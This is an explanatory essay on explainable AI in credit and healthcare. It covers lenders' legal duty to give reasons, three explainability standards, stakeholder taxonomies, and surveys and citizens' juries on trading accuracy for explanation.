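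Since the 1970s, long before anyone used the term "explainable AI", American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires lenders that rely on a credit report to disclose, among other things, the credit score they used and the key factors that lowered it.

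The American duty covers only credit, unlike the European ones, but within credit it applies more widely. It applies whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer. Applicants also don't need to know that an algorithm was involved or work out what to ask for.

The reasons a lender gives must describe factors it actually considered. The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender to disclose the actual reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness, and gives the age of a car as an example. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the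 applicant.

Lenders also have some freedom in picking the principal reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for credit scorecards and allows others. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who barely passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. In a made-up example, an applicant scores 10 points for income and 12 for existing debts. The averages among people who barely passed are 25 and 24, so the applicant falls short by 15 on income and 12 on debts, and income is the main reason. The averages among all applicants are 22 and 30, so the shortfalls are 12 and 18, and debts are the main reason. When a scorecard has a dozen factors and the notice lists only four reasons, the choice of method can determine whether the applicant hears about a factor at all.

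### Standards and the people who write them

Laws leave many such details open, and standards could in principle settle them. Three prominent documents on explainability have quite different goals.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, proposes four principles for explainable AI (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*). A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. Its intended audience should be able to understand these explanations, and they should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The system should also recognise its limits. For example, a program for identifying birds should not name a species when someone shows it an apple. The principles apply only to systems that are already intended or required to be explainable.

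Phillips and colleagues begin with a story about one author's father, who trusted his cancer treatment because he understood his oncologist's explanation of the illness and the options. He would also have trusted the wrong treatment if the doctor had explained it clearly. The third principle is a partial safeguard because it distinguishes an explanation's accuracy from how well people understand it. These can conflict, and under the principles the balance between them depends on the audience and the task.

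The seven authors all belong to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. They drew on a public workshop and a public comment period, so outsiders could object. But they say that the agency's legal mandates, White House directions, and the needs of US industry, other federal agencies and AI researchers inform NIST's priorities in AI. They don't list the needs of borrowers, patients or defendants, although the report's first examples of why explanations matter are loans, diagnoses and jail sentences.

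The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, took a more practical approach in its standard 7001, published in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which defines up to five levels of transparency for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For a robot's users, a manual is enough to meet level 1. Level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 requires one that answers "what would you do if...?".

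The draft covers loan recommendation systems as well as robots, but it has no separate group for people about whom a system decides. If the loan officer is the user, they can get an answer to "why?" at level 3. The applicant seems to belong with the general public, whose first levels require a system to identify itself as a machine and to provide information about the data it collects. A company could treat the applicant as a user, but the draft doesn't require it to. The lack of a separate group may partly result from the standard's origins. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard's sponsors were three IEEE societies concerned with vehicles, transport and robotics, where accident investigators are an obvious audience. Nine of the 13 people who described the draft worked at universities and four at companies.

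A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a user manual can be enough. Winfield and colleagues recognise that claiming compliance without giving details would mislead, and want companies to report the level for every group. They also admit that the drafters sometimes found it hard to foresee what people would want transparency for, which made it hard to decide what to require.

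The third document, TS 6254, is a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers explanation methods in much more detail than the other two. ISO/IEC (2025) set the "overarching goal" of evaluating how trustworthy AI systems are. This is a better goal than increasing trust, because an evaluation can show that a system doesn't deserve trust. The specification lists the objectives of ten kinds of stakeholder, including the "AI subject", a category for affected people that the IEEE draft lacks. However, the examples of explainability goals in its introduction are those of developers, users, service providers and policy makers.

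The draft specification that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in March 2025 defines an explanation loosely, allowing it to express either a "rationale" or a "justification". A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a justification gives information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. So if a bank's network refused an applicant because of their postcode, a statement that their income was too low could still count as an explanation, provided that low income would have been a sufficient reason. That statement would not describe what the bank "actually applied", so a company could follow the specification's definition and still break the law. The statement would also fail NIST's third principle.

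A joint committee of ISO and IEC prepared TS 6254. National standards bodies take part in such committees, and the American one ran the secretariat. The foreword doesn't name the committee's members, so outsiders can't tell from it whether any AI subjects had a say in the objectives listed for them. Anyone who wants to read those objectives has to buy the document for 204 Swiss francs.

### What companies still decide

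Companies have the most freedom in choosing which true statement to make. Suppose the bank's network would have approved the applicant if their income had been £45,000, or if only their postcode had been different. The judgment in CK's case requires the bank to let the applicant understand that it used the postcode. But the judges didn't specify which changes in the data a counterfactual must cover, and the bank would prefer to talk about income. The applicant might then spend a year trying to earn more without learning that a different postcode would have been enough. American lenders have less room to leave out the postcode if it was a principal reason, though they can choose the method that ranks the reasons.

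Companies also largely decide how to check their explanations. European and American law both require the stated reasons to be the real ones, but neither prescribes a test of faithfulness for a neural network or requires a company to show that applicants understood the explanation. Regulators can narrow these choices with guidance, as the UK's data protection authority has tried to do, but someone usually has to complain before anyone examines an individual explanation. CK had good reason to complain, because the agency described her credit as excellent, which plainly didn't fit the refusal. Most false explanations will not contradict the decision so obviously. A lender that wants to avoid complaints therefore has an incentive to give the explanation that applicants will find most reasonable, even if another would be closer to what the model did.

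## Who needs an explanation, and of what?

When the bank uses its model to refuse the applicant who earns £30,000, at least five parties, including the applicant, might each want something different explained.

| Who asks | Likely questions | What would help to answer them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | Did the bank have my details right? Was this fair? What would change the result? | The data the network used, and counterfactuals, including one that changes only the postcode |
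| Loan officer | Should I follow this recommendation? What do I tell the customer? | A feature attribution, similar earlier cases, and the network's known weaknesses |
| Developer | Is the network relying on something it shouldn't? | Feature attributions for many applications, and an overview of the whole model |
| Regulator | Does the bank discriminate? Does it give applicants its real reasons? | An overview of the model, refusal rates by group, and tests of faithfulness |
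| Community group | Why does the bank refuse so many people around here? Why does it use this system at all? | Refusal rates by postcode, and the bank's reasons for adopting the system |

Some entries in the last column are not explanations of an output. Refusal rates are statistics about many decisions, and the bank's reasons for adopting the system are in its board papers, if they are written down.

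The column is also only a rough guide. Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021), in *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, found no clear mapping from people's needs to the technical properties of explanation methods. One property may serve several needs, and one need may depend on several seemingly unrelated properties. They propose describing each method on a standard "ID card", asking stakeholders about their needs with a questionnaire, and then matching methods to needs afresh for every use.

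Some companies have begun to design for several audiences. *Explainable AI: roles and stakeholders, desirements and challenges* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) describes an IBM demonstration of a loan system with separate screens for the bank customer, the loan officer and the data scientist, but none for the regulator or the community group.

### Sorting people by job or by what they know

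Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, argue that people disagree about what "explainable" means because they belong to four communities with different motives. Developers want to test and debug their applications. Theorists want to understand how neural networks work. Ethicists, who include lawyers, journalists and politicians, want assurance that a system is fair and accountable. Users want help deciding how to act on an output.

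Preece and colleagues connect these motives to a distinction from software engineering. Verification means checking that a system was built correctly, and validation means checking that it was the right system to build. They admit that they may be overgeneralising, but suggest that developers and theorists focus on verification and so prefer explanations drawn from a model's inner workings. They think users and ethicists care more about validation, for which post-hoc explanations are often useful. At the bank, an engineer could verify that the network predicts repayments accurately, but a community group could still object to building a lending system that relies on postcodes.

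The category of "users" in this scheme is too broad to help much with the refused loan. In their insurance company example, Preece and colleagues count the staff who operate the tool, the company's director and its clients all as users, although a client and a director may want opposite things. They also say that the other three communities write most of the literature and that users generally don't contribute to it.

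*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster et al., 2021) distinguishes five classes of stakeholders: users, such as loan officers; affected parties, such as loan applicants; developers; regulators; and "deployers", who decide to bring a system into use. It lists 29 interests that explanations are supposed to serve, drawn from more than 100 publications, and assigns each to one or more of these classes.

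Langer and colleagues link 13 of the interests specifically to users and only three to affected parties, namely fairness, morality and informed consent. They list privacy as an interest of users, although the bank holds the applicant's data, not the loan officer's. The ability to contest a decision is not on the list. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that most of the publications merely claim that explanations serve these interests, and that they themselves often used common sense to assign an interest to a class. So the list reflects what researchers have had in mind more than what applicants need.

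*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes each person by what they know and, separately, by what they are trying to do, instead of assigning them to a class. Knowledge can be formal (from textbooks), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. A person's needs have three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The middle level has seven objectives, including debugging a model, justifying a decision to someone else, and contesting a decision. The bottom level consists of tasks such as detecting discrimination. One task can serve several objectives. If somebody shows that the network penalises certain postcodes, the applicant can use the finding to contest the refusal, the regulator to enforce the law,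 and the developer to fix the model.

This scheme has a place for the community group, whose members may know their neighbourhood well but nothing about neural networks. Using the example of a lending system, Suresh and colleagues consider an explanation incomplete if it covers the model and the data but leaves out what shaped the data, such as redlining, the American practice of denying loans to whole districts, often those where Black people lived. They also point out that lawyers, judges and activists, as well as the person affected, may want to contest a decision. *Two Means to an End Goal*, a 2025 paper on public-sector AI, likewise counts third parties among those who can challenge a system. It notes that many policy texts do not specify whether explanations should come before or after decisions. The timing matters a lot to a community group, which can still oppose the system before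 the decisions start but can mostly only help people to appeal afterwards.

Suresh and colleagues tested their scheme by using it to classify the people and needs in 58 papers, and found that it fitted them consistently. This shows that the vocabulary is flexible, but it does not show whether designers who use it produce better explanations.

Hoffman and colleagues reached a similar view of job roles after interviewing 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Nearly all had worked in more than one role, for example as both a developer and an end user, and people in different roles sometimes wanted the same explanation. *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, a 2025 critique of stakeholder classifications, also warns that one person can hold several positions, and criticises a recent scheme for including a class called "society" that might contain everyone.

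### From an explanation to a satisfied interest

Even when we know what someone wants, an explanation may not provide it. Langer and colleagues break the process into steps, which the example of the refused loan can illustrate.

Suppose the applicant wants fair treatment. The bank runs an explanation method, in this case a search for counterfactuals, and finds that the network would have approved the loan if the postcode had been different. The applicant learns from this information that the network used the postcode. That understanding affects whether the applicant's interest in fair treatment is satisfied. If it isn't, the process starts again with a different method or more information. Context matters throughout, since people under time pressure may understand less from the same information, and people who receive bad news tend to want more information.

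The process can fail at any step, so an experimenter who measures only the final result cannot tell what went wrong. The information may misrepresent the model, or the applicant may misunderstand it, or understand it and find it useless.

Langer and colleagues also distinguish two parts of satisfying an interest. The *epistemic* part is being able to tell whether the system has the property one cares about, and the *substantial* part is the system really having it. The applicant who learns about the postcode can now judge whether the network is fair, which satisfies the epistemic part, but the network remains as unfair as before until someone changes it. An explanation can always contribute to the epistemic part but often has no direct effect on the substantial part.

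An explanation can help people judge how much to trust a system and also lower their trust in it. For example, a loan officer who learns where a neural network tends to fail can better decide how much to trust it, and may trust it less as a result.

### What people ask when they get the chance

Researchers devised all these schemes. To find out what other people would want to know, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, most of them from a job agency and an apartment complex for retired people. Half considered an algorithm that Austria's employment agency had planned to use to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work, and half considered a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people's health. The systems would affect some of the participants directly, while others were job counsellors,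 care workers or a doctor who might use them.

Participants imagined voting in a small referendum on whether to adopt the system, and first had 30 minutes to question the researcher. For the last 15 minutes, they also had a list of questions that earlier researchers had collected from AI practitioners.

Participants asked 187 questions about technical specifications, 89 about how people would use the system, 69 about its background and consequences, and 43 about data. The technical total is misleading because many of those questions, and most of the ones about data, came up only after participants had seen the practitioners' list. Eighteen questions, mostly about the employment algorithm, were about why anyone wanted to introduce the system. Schmude and colleagues point out that explanations of AI typically leave this out.

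One exchange closely resembles the postcode case. A job counsellor asked what the input "regional labour market" meant, and learned that it also stood in for where a jobseeker lived. "I find that quite discriminatory, I have to say," the counsellor replied, and later voted against the employment algorithm. In total, five people voted for it, six voted against and one abstained, while 11 of 12 voted for the wristband.

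The answers did not reliably make people feel they understood more. Four participants rated their understanding higher at the end and six rated it lower, perhaps because they had discovered how much they didn't know. Nine became more confident in their decision, but this did not seem to depend on understanding. The sample is small, and the participants were deciding whether to adopt a system. Someone a system has just turned down might care less about its purpose and more about their own file.

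A larger survey did ask people to imagine themselves in that position. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, assigned 698 Americans to one of six scenarios and asked them to rank six styles of explanation. Overall, people preferred an account of every factor, but those who imagined that a bank had refused them a loan preferred a counterfactual or a comparison with a successful applicant.

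But the comments suggest that preferences are a poor guide to what people need. About a fifth of participants justified their ranking by citing particular factors, and they tended to like explanations that mentioned factors they already thought were important. "Income matters," one wrote about the loan. An applicant who thinks this way might not question an unfaithful explanation that cited income.

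The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran an online experiment to test whether explanations help people notice that a credit decision is wrong (*Credit where credit is due*, 2025). Some of the decisions rested on incorrect data and others on flawed logic. Participants welcomed extra information and felt more confident about disagreeing with the algorithm, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). But AFIA, a finance industry association, reports that listing the data the algorithm had used made it harder for participants to spot incorrect data, though it helped them challenge flawed logic. This is awkward, because an applicant who wants to check their details would naturally ask for such a list.

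People may also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. An applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough might infer that income was the most important factor, but the counterfactual doesn't show that. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) uses interviews to examine these "out-of-scope" readings, and argues that more information may not correct them unless someone also points out the mistaken inference.

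Professionals seem to want something different. Only about half of the people Hoffman and colleagues interviewed asked for more and better explanations, though the researchers had expected all of them to. Eleven of the 18 said they wanted to know what data went into the system or to see how it behaved in more situations. Many preferred to question an engineer or experiment with the system themselves. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) draws on this and other studies to argue that people need to understand the inputs as well as the model. For example, a feature attribution that gives "credit utilisation" a score of minus 12 doesn't help someone who doesn't know what the term means.

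Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, asked similar questions about large language models. They interviewed 71 people connected with ten private organisations, including developers, designers, product managers and legal staff. People most often needed to know what design decisions the makers had taken (53%) and what reasoning had led to an output (47%). Only 2% mentioned measures of fairness. Developers wanted technical details for choosing and debugging models, while designers and product managers often focused on what to tell customers, partly to win their support.

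These early results come from the researchers' own professional networks and provide very little evidence about the public. One person out of 71 would be 1.4%, so the repeated figure of 2% must come from a smaller group. That figure also implies that the breakdown by role included just one end user.

### When one person's answer is another's problem

The best-known conflict is between being open about how a system works and preventing people from gaming it. Langer and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who asks why they scored badly on a selection test. A good answer might help future applicants cheat, and the test would stop working.

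In lending, the strength of this objection depends on the model. If an explanation leads an applicant to earn more or pay off debts, the bank gets a safer borrower. But if the model uses the number of credit cards a person has, applicants could close a few just before applying and still be just as likely to default. The bank therefore has most to fear from explaining a model that relies on superficial signs, and applicants have good reason to question such a model.

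Companies also want people to accept their systems. Langer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who received more information about an automated hiring system found it more transparent but accepted it less. A regulator who wants transparency would therefore have reason to require that information, while a company that wants acceptance would have reason to withhold it.

Other conflicts involve secrecy and privacy. Balayn and colleagues' interviewees worried that technical details could reveal business secrets or help attackers. One team that assessed the quality of language models needed information about customers to check for social bias, but could not get it. The comparison with a successful applicant, which was so popular in the loan survey, requires the bank to disclose something about another customer's finances, unless it invents a typical customer.

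The applicant and the community group can also disagree, even though both object to the refusal. An applicant who mainly wants a loan by next spring may be satisfied to hear that £45,000 would be enough, but the group wants to know about the postcode. If the bank responds to complaints by helping those applicants qualify next time, the people most likely to expose the pattern lose their reason to pursue it.

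The bank could avoid some of these conflicts by telling each party something different, but somebody would still have to decide who sees which version. For example, a regulator could examine a formula that competitors never see. Preece and colleagues propose a layered explanation, with a trace of the model's workings for developers, a justification of the output for users, and evidence of wider good behaviour for users and ethicists. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) goes further and uses AI agents to write different accounts of the same evidence for different readers. It assumes that patients require "accessible and non-alarming communication", but a patient with an alarming result might prefer to be told how serious it is.

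A list of needs can't settle whose should come first. If we ranked groups by their number of interests, users would beat affected parties 13 to three, but only because researchers have written more about users. The developer might come first if we went by how many people benefit, since one repair to the model helps every later applicant. The applicant has the most to lose from this particular refusal and the fewest other ways to find out what happened, whereas the loan officer can call an engineer. Langer and colleagues would weigh such claims case by case, using moral and legal argument. Balayn and colleagues conclude that the needs people report cannot by themselves determine what companies must disclose, and leave open who should decide.

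## When explanation costs accuracy, which does the public prefer?

To explain its refusals properly, the bank might have to replace its neural network with a simpler model that makes more mistakes. Applicants would then get better reasons, but the bank would turn away more people who would have repaid. DARPA's managers assumed this accuracy-explainability trade-off from the start, but other researchers dispute it. Several teams have asked the public to choose anyway, and their results seem to conflict. When 36 British jurors considered medical decisions, nearly all chose the most accurate system, which gave no explanation. In a survey of 1,027 Danes, also about medicine, respondents gave explanation about four times as much weight as performance.

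### Two juries and three systems

A citizens' jury is a small group, chosen to resemble the population, that hears evidence for several days, deliberates and votes on a policy question. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, wanted help writing guidance, so it commissioned two juries in February 2019 with a patient safety research centre in Manchester. One jury was in Manchester and the other in Coventry. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The organisers picked 18 people for each jury from 451 applicants across both, matching the English population on age, gender, ethnicity and education. They also tried to match the range of opinion in a national survey about automated decisions. Each juror received £500 for the five days.

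Jurors spent the first two days hearing from expert witnesses. One explained the trade-off and another explained the law. Andre Freitas argued for putting accuracy first, and Alan Winfield, who also worked on the IEEE transparency standard, argued for explanations. Over the next two days, the jurors considered four decisions: diagnosing a stroke, matching a donated kidney to a patient, shortlisting job candidates, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme as an alternative to prosecution. For each decision, they chose among the same three systems, which were 75%, 85% and 95% accurate, according to the ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019).

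| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (expert system) | 75% | Full | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B (random forest) | 85% | Partial | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C (deep learning) | 95% | None | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

System A was less accurate than a human expert, but people could always trace its reasoning from start to finish. System B, which combines many decision trees, was about as accurate as an expert, and people could know which inputs affected its output but not how. System C was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

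In 100 cases, system A would get 25 wrong and system C five, so the 15 jurors who chose A for criminal justice accepted five times as many wrong decisions in return for a full explanation. The recruitment result is less solid than it looks, because 14 of the 20 votes for system B came from Coventry, while the Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems.

In the medical cases, jurors thought mostly about what a mistake would do to the patient. A wrong stroke diagnosis could kill someone, and a badly matched kidney would be wasted when another patient could have used it. Jurors also noted that doctors don't normally explain to stroke patients how they reached the diagnosis. One juror compared a transplant to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you've won but not the order the balls came up in. The comparison fits patients who get a kidney, but a patient whom the system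 passes over is in much the same position as the refused loan applicant, and might well want to know why.

Jurors saw more use for explanations in the other two cases, recruitment and criminal justice. A rejected candidate could learn what to improve, and an offender could work on specific problems during rehabilitation. Accuracy also seemed less meaningful in these cases. Jurors doubted that a job always has one best candidate, and one wrote that accuracy mattered less in criminal justice because the data were "so subjective anyway". They worried that systems would pick up prejudices from historical data, and thought people could correct this more easily in an explainable system. Some pointed out that human decisions are often biased too, and hoped that AI would help.

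Most jurors cared less about explanations when they wouldn't expect a human to give one. Only one wanted an AI to explain a decision that a person would not normally explain, and none thought AI decisions need an explanation in every context. Nobody asked the jurors about loans, but by their reasoning a loan is more like a job application than a transplant, because lenders already give reasons, applicants can change some of the things that count against them, and past lending may have been unfair.

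The ICO gives several reasons for caution about the results. The organisers knew that some experts consider the choice between accuracy and explanation a false one, but wanted jurors to face a clear decision. They left out information about how robust the accurate systems would be. The questions may also have encouraged jurors to think about the majority of people, who receive a correct decision. When the ICO later discussed the results with people from industry, some doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed.

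The four cases also had different kinds of witnesses. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports people after a stroke, but the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were professionals who might use the systems, rather than rejected candidates or offenders.

The official report finds that the juries clearly preferred accuracy in some settings. McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, interprets the same juries' responses in terms of ambivalence, and argues that additional measures and other forms of explanation could have led to different findings. The jurors' answers to another question suggest that many were ambivalent. Thirteen of the 36 said it was very or fairly important for a kidney patient to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that gave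 one, so at least ten voted to do without an explanation they considered important.

### Valuing an explanation and giving it up

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports the same ambivalence in seven studies with 2,475 people. In the first five, participants only rated how important it was, from 1 to 5, that an AI's decisions could be explained or understood.

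First, 170 Americans rated 20 uses of AI. Their median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only recommended one. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons then gave average ratings of about 3.7, and rated high-stakes uses about 1.5 points higher than low-stakes ones.

Parole differs from photo albums in many ways besides the stakes, so Nussberger and colleagues also varied the stakes of the same decision. They asked 84 people about five tasks, such as allocating vaccines and hiring. People rated explanations 0.85 points more important when the stakes were higher and 0.49 points more important when the resource was scarce. Another 261 people rated the importance of explanations for AI models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Their ratings were slightly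 lower for more accurate models, but the average never fell below 3.72.

In the last two studies, participants used a slider to choose a point between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The average was on the accuracy side in both studies, at −0.36 among 112 people and −0.32 in a representative sample of 1,344 Americans, where zero is the midpoint. Participants leaned further towards accuracy when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, although these were the conditions in which people had rated explanations most important.

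The two results are consistent because the ratings measure how much people value an explanation, while the slider measures how much they value it compared with accuracy. Suppose that higher stakes raise the value someone places on explanation from 3 to 4, and on accuracy from 3.5 to 5. This person now cares more about explanations, but the gap in favour of accuracy has grown from 0.5 to 1.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that the public gives up explanations when the stakes are high. Calculated from the test statistics, both averages were only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. Most people may have wanted a compromise, or strong preferences in both directions may have partly cancelled out. In the larger study, raising the stakes moved the average by 0.06 standard deviations and scarcity moved it by 0.03. Nussberger and colleagues call these effects extremely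 small.

The extreme options make the result harder to interpret. An AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well someone can explain it, so it's a bit surprising that people didn't move the slider further. Participants had also read a definition of accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which Nussberger and colleagues admit may have made accuracy more attractive.

They still worry about the preference for accuracy, because it leads to what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls "intellectual debt", in which people use answers without understanding them. A doctor can prescribe a drug that works for unknown reasons, but may then fail to foresee how it will interact with another drug. A hospital could have a similar problem if one opaque system diagnosed its patients and another decided who got scarce treatments.

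### How choices become weights

The Danish survey, reported in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021), used a different method. Its researchers used conjoint analysis to infer how important each feature was to people from the choices they made, instead of asking them directly.

Two focus groups and earlier research suggested six features of a medical AI that might matter to patients. Each respondent then saw 12 sets of three imaginary systems that combined these features differently, and picked the best system in each set or "None of these". For example, one system might be significantly better than a physician but unable to explain its decisions, while another was only as good as a physician but could explain its decisions as well as a physician could.

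A statistical model gives each version of a feature a number, called its part-worth, and treats a system's appeal as the sum of its part-worths. Software estimates the part-worths that best fit people's choices. If people keep picking systems that leave a physician responsible, even when other features differ, physician responsibility gets a high part-worth. The table shows the results.

| Feature | Versions and part-worths | Weight |
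| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility for the decision | Physician 1.900; system −1.900 | 46.8% |
| Explanation | As explainable as a physician's decision 1.106; less explainable −0.270; none −0.836 | 27.3% |
| Discrimination | Tested for bias 0.602; not tested −0.602 | 14.8% |
| Performance | Significantly better than a physician 0.267; somewhat better 0.052; equally good −0.319 | 6.6% |
| Type of decision | Diagnosis 0.123; treatment planning −0.123 | 3.0% |
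| Severity of disease | Less severe only 0.060; any severity −0.060 | 1.5% |

The weights can be reproduced by dividing each feature's highest part-worth by the sum of those part-worths, 4.058. Explanation's is 1.106, which gives 27.3%. A more common method uses the gap between each feature's best and worst versions. The gaps total 7.898, with 1.942 for explanation and 0.586 for performance, so their weights would be 24.6% and 7.4%. Both methods rank the six features in the same order.

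The part-worths can also be added to compare whole systems. A system that is significantly better than a physician but gives no explanation scores 0.267 − 0.836 = −0.569. One that is only as good as a physician but equally explainable scores −0.319 + 1.106 = 0.787. Under the usual logit formula for converting such scores into choices, about 80% of people would pick the explainable system if the two were otherwise alike.

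But the weights depend on which versions the survey included. Every system was at least as good as a physician, because Ploug and colleagues thought hospitals were unlikely to introduce a worse one. They acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have changed the weight of performance. Suppose they had added a dangerously bad system and the performance gap had grown from 0.586 to 3. By the gap method, performance would have weighed 29% and explanation 19%, even though nobody's preferences had changed. The 6.6% therefore measures how much Danes care about an AI being better than a doctor when it is already as good as one, and is little guide to how they would feel about a worse one.

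Younger, better-educated and urban respondents were among those who cared more about performance, but the differences did not fundamentally change the ranking. Experts can have quite different priorities. Ploug and colleagues cite a study of industry experts choosing a system to help maintain aircraft turbines, in which performance had a weight of 61% and explainability 20%.

### A survey that let people avoid the choice

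Two British research institutes have put the trade-off to larger samples. For the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, 4,010 adults in Britain answered a survey in November and December 2022. They read that it may not always be possible to explain how an AI system made a decision, and then chose the statement closest to their own opinion:

| Statement | Share |
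| --- | --- |
| The most accurate decision is more important than an explanation | 10% |
| In some circumstances there should be an explanation, even if it makes the decision less accurate | 26% |
| There should always be an explanation, even if it makes all decisions less accurate | 22% |
| Humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them | 31% |

The institutes conclude that the public values explainability over accuracy. But the most popular answer avoids the choice, and someone might pick it out of distrust of machines, whatever they think about explanations. The first three answers account for 58% of the sample. Within that group, 17% put accuracy first, 38% always wanted an explanation, and 45% wanted one in some circumstances. So the most common view among people who accepted the choice was similar to that of the jurors. (The institutes' report also cites the juries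 as having found that people prioritise explainability over accuracy, which is the opposite of what happened in both medical cases.)

A second survey, in late 2024, covered 3,513 adults across the UK. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision, including 37% who wanted humans to decide, and only 8% put accuracy first. The 2022 figures were 53%, 31% and 10%, but it isn't clear that opinion has changed. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself reports little change. In *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, NatCen, which carried out the second survey, puts the share who wanted humans to decide at 31% rather than 37%.

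In both surveys, younger people were more likely to want explanations only in some circumstances, and older people were more likely to want humans to decide. Neither survey specified how much less accurate an explainable system would be. "Less accurate" could mean one extra mistake in a thousand cases or one in five, and many people would presumably accept the first but not the second.

### Why the answers differ

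The researchers asked people to choose between very different things.

| | van der Veer and colleagues | Nussberger and colleagues | Ploug and colleagues | Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least accurate option | Right in 75% of cases | Not at all accurate | As good as a physician | Not specified |
| Most accurate option | Right in 95% of cases | Completely accurate | Significantly better than a physician | Not specified |
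| Human responsibility | Not a separate choice | Not a separate choice | Physician or system | One answer has humans decide |
| Deliberation | Five days, with witnesses | None | None | None |
| Result | Accuracy in medicine; mixed elsewhere | Slight lean to accuracy | Explanation over extra performance | Explanation, or human decisions |

The conflict between the jurors and the Danes is the most striking, since both were considering medicine. We can use the part-worths to estimate how the Danes would have chosen between the jurors' options. In the medical cases, the jurors' main alternative to system C was system B, which was about as accurate as an expert and partly explainable. The nearest Danish equivalent, a system as good as a physician but less explainable, scores −0.319 − 0.270 = −0.589. The equivalent of system C, which is significantly better than a physician but gives no explanation,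 scores −0.569, so the two are practically tied.

So Danes did not object to unexplained AI in every case. They strongly favoured explanations because they could have an AI that was as explainable as a doctor and just as good. The jurors, by contrast, could get a full explanation only from a system that was wrong in a quarter of cases.

A tie is still far from the 31 votes to five for stroke, so the options can explain only part of the difference. The jurors saw exact percentages, which may have made the benefit of system C more vivid than "significantly better" would have. They also spent five days hearing evidence and arguing with each other. This might have led them to think harder about medical errors, or the witnesses and the framing might have pushed them towards accuracy. No comparison group voted on the same systems without deliberating, so we can't tell how much the five days mattered.

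Responsibility may matter too. It was the feature Danes cared about most, and jurors raised it even though it wasn't a separate option for them. One asked who would be responsible if system C made a fatal misdiagnosis. Others were comfortable with an unexplained kidney match but expected a doctor to deliver the news and answer questions. People may need an explanation less when a doctor is responsible, or they may want the doctor to have an explanation in order to exercise that responsibility properly. Ploug and colleagues report a separate part-worth for each feature, so their results don't show whether responsibility affects how much people value explanation.

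My best guess is that most people first want an AI to be about as accurate as the human it would replace. Beyond that point, they will often choose a good explanation over more accuracy, unless the extra accuracy prevents a lot of serious harm. The evidence comes mainly from medicine, so this guess is worth testing directly on loan decisions.

### Does an explanation have to cost accuracy?

People were choosing on the assumption that explanation costs accuracy, which may be wrong. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz say a trade-off is genuine only if it is impossible to satisfy both aims at once and the choice is hard because each option is better in some relevant way. If the bank can find an interpretable model that is as accurate as its neural network, it has no trade-off to make. They argue that developers who specify clearly where and for what purpose they will use a model can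 either find one that meets both aims or see that one option is better, without making a moral judgement.

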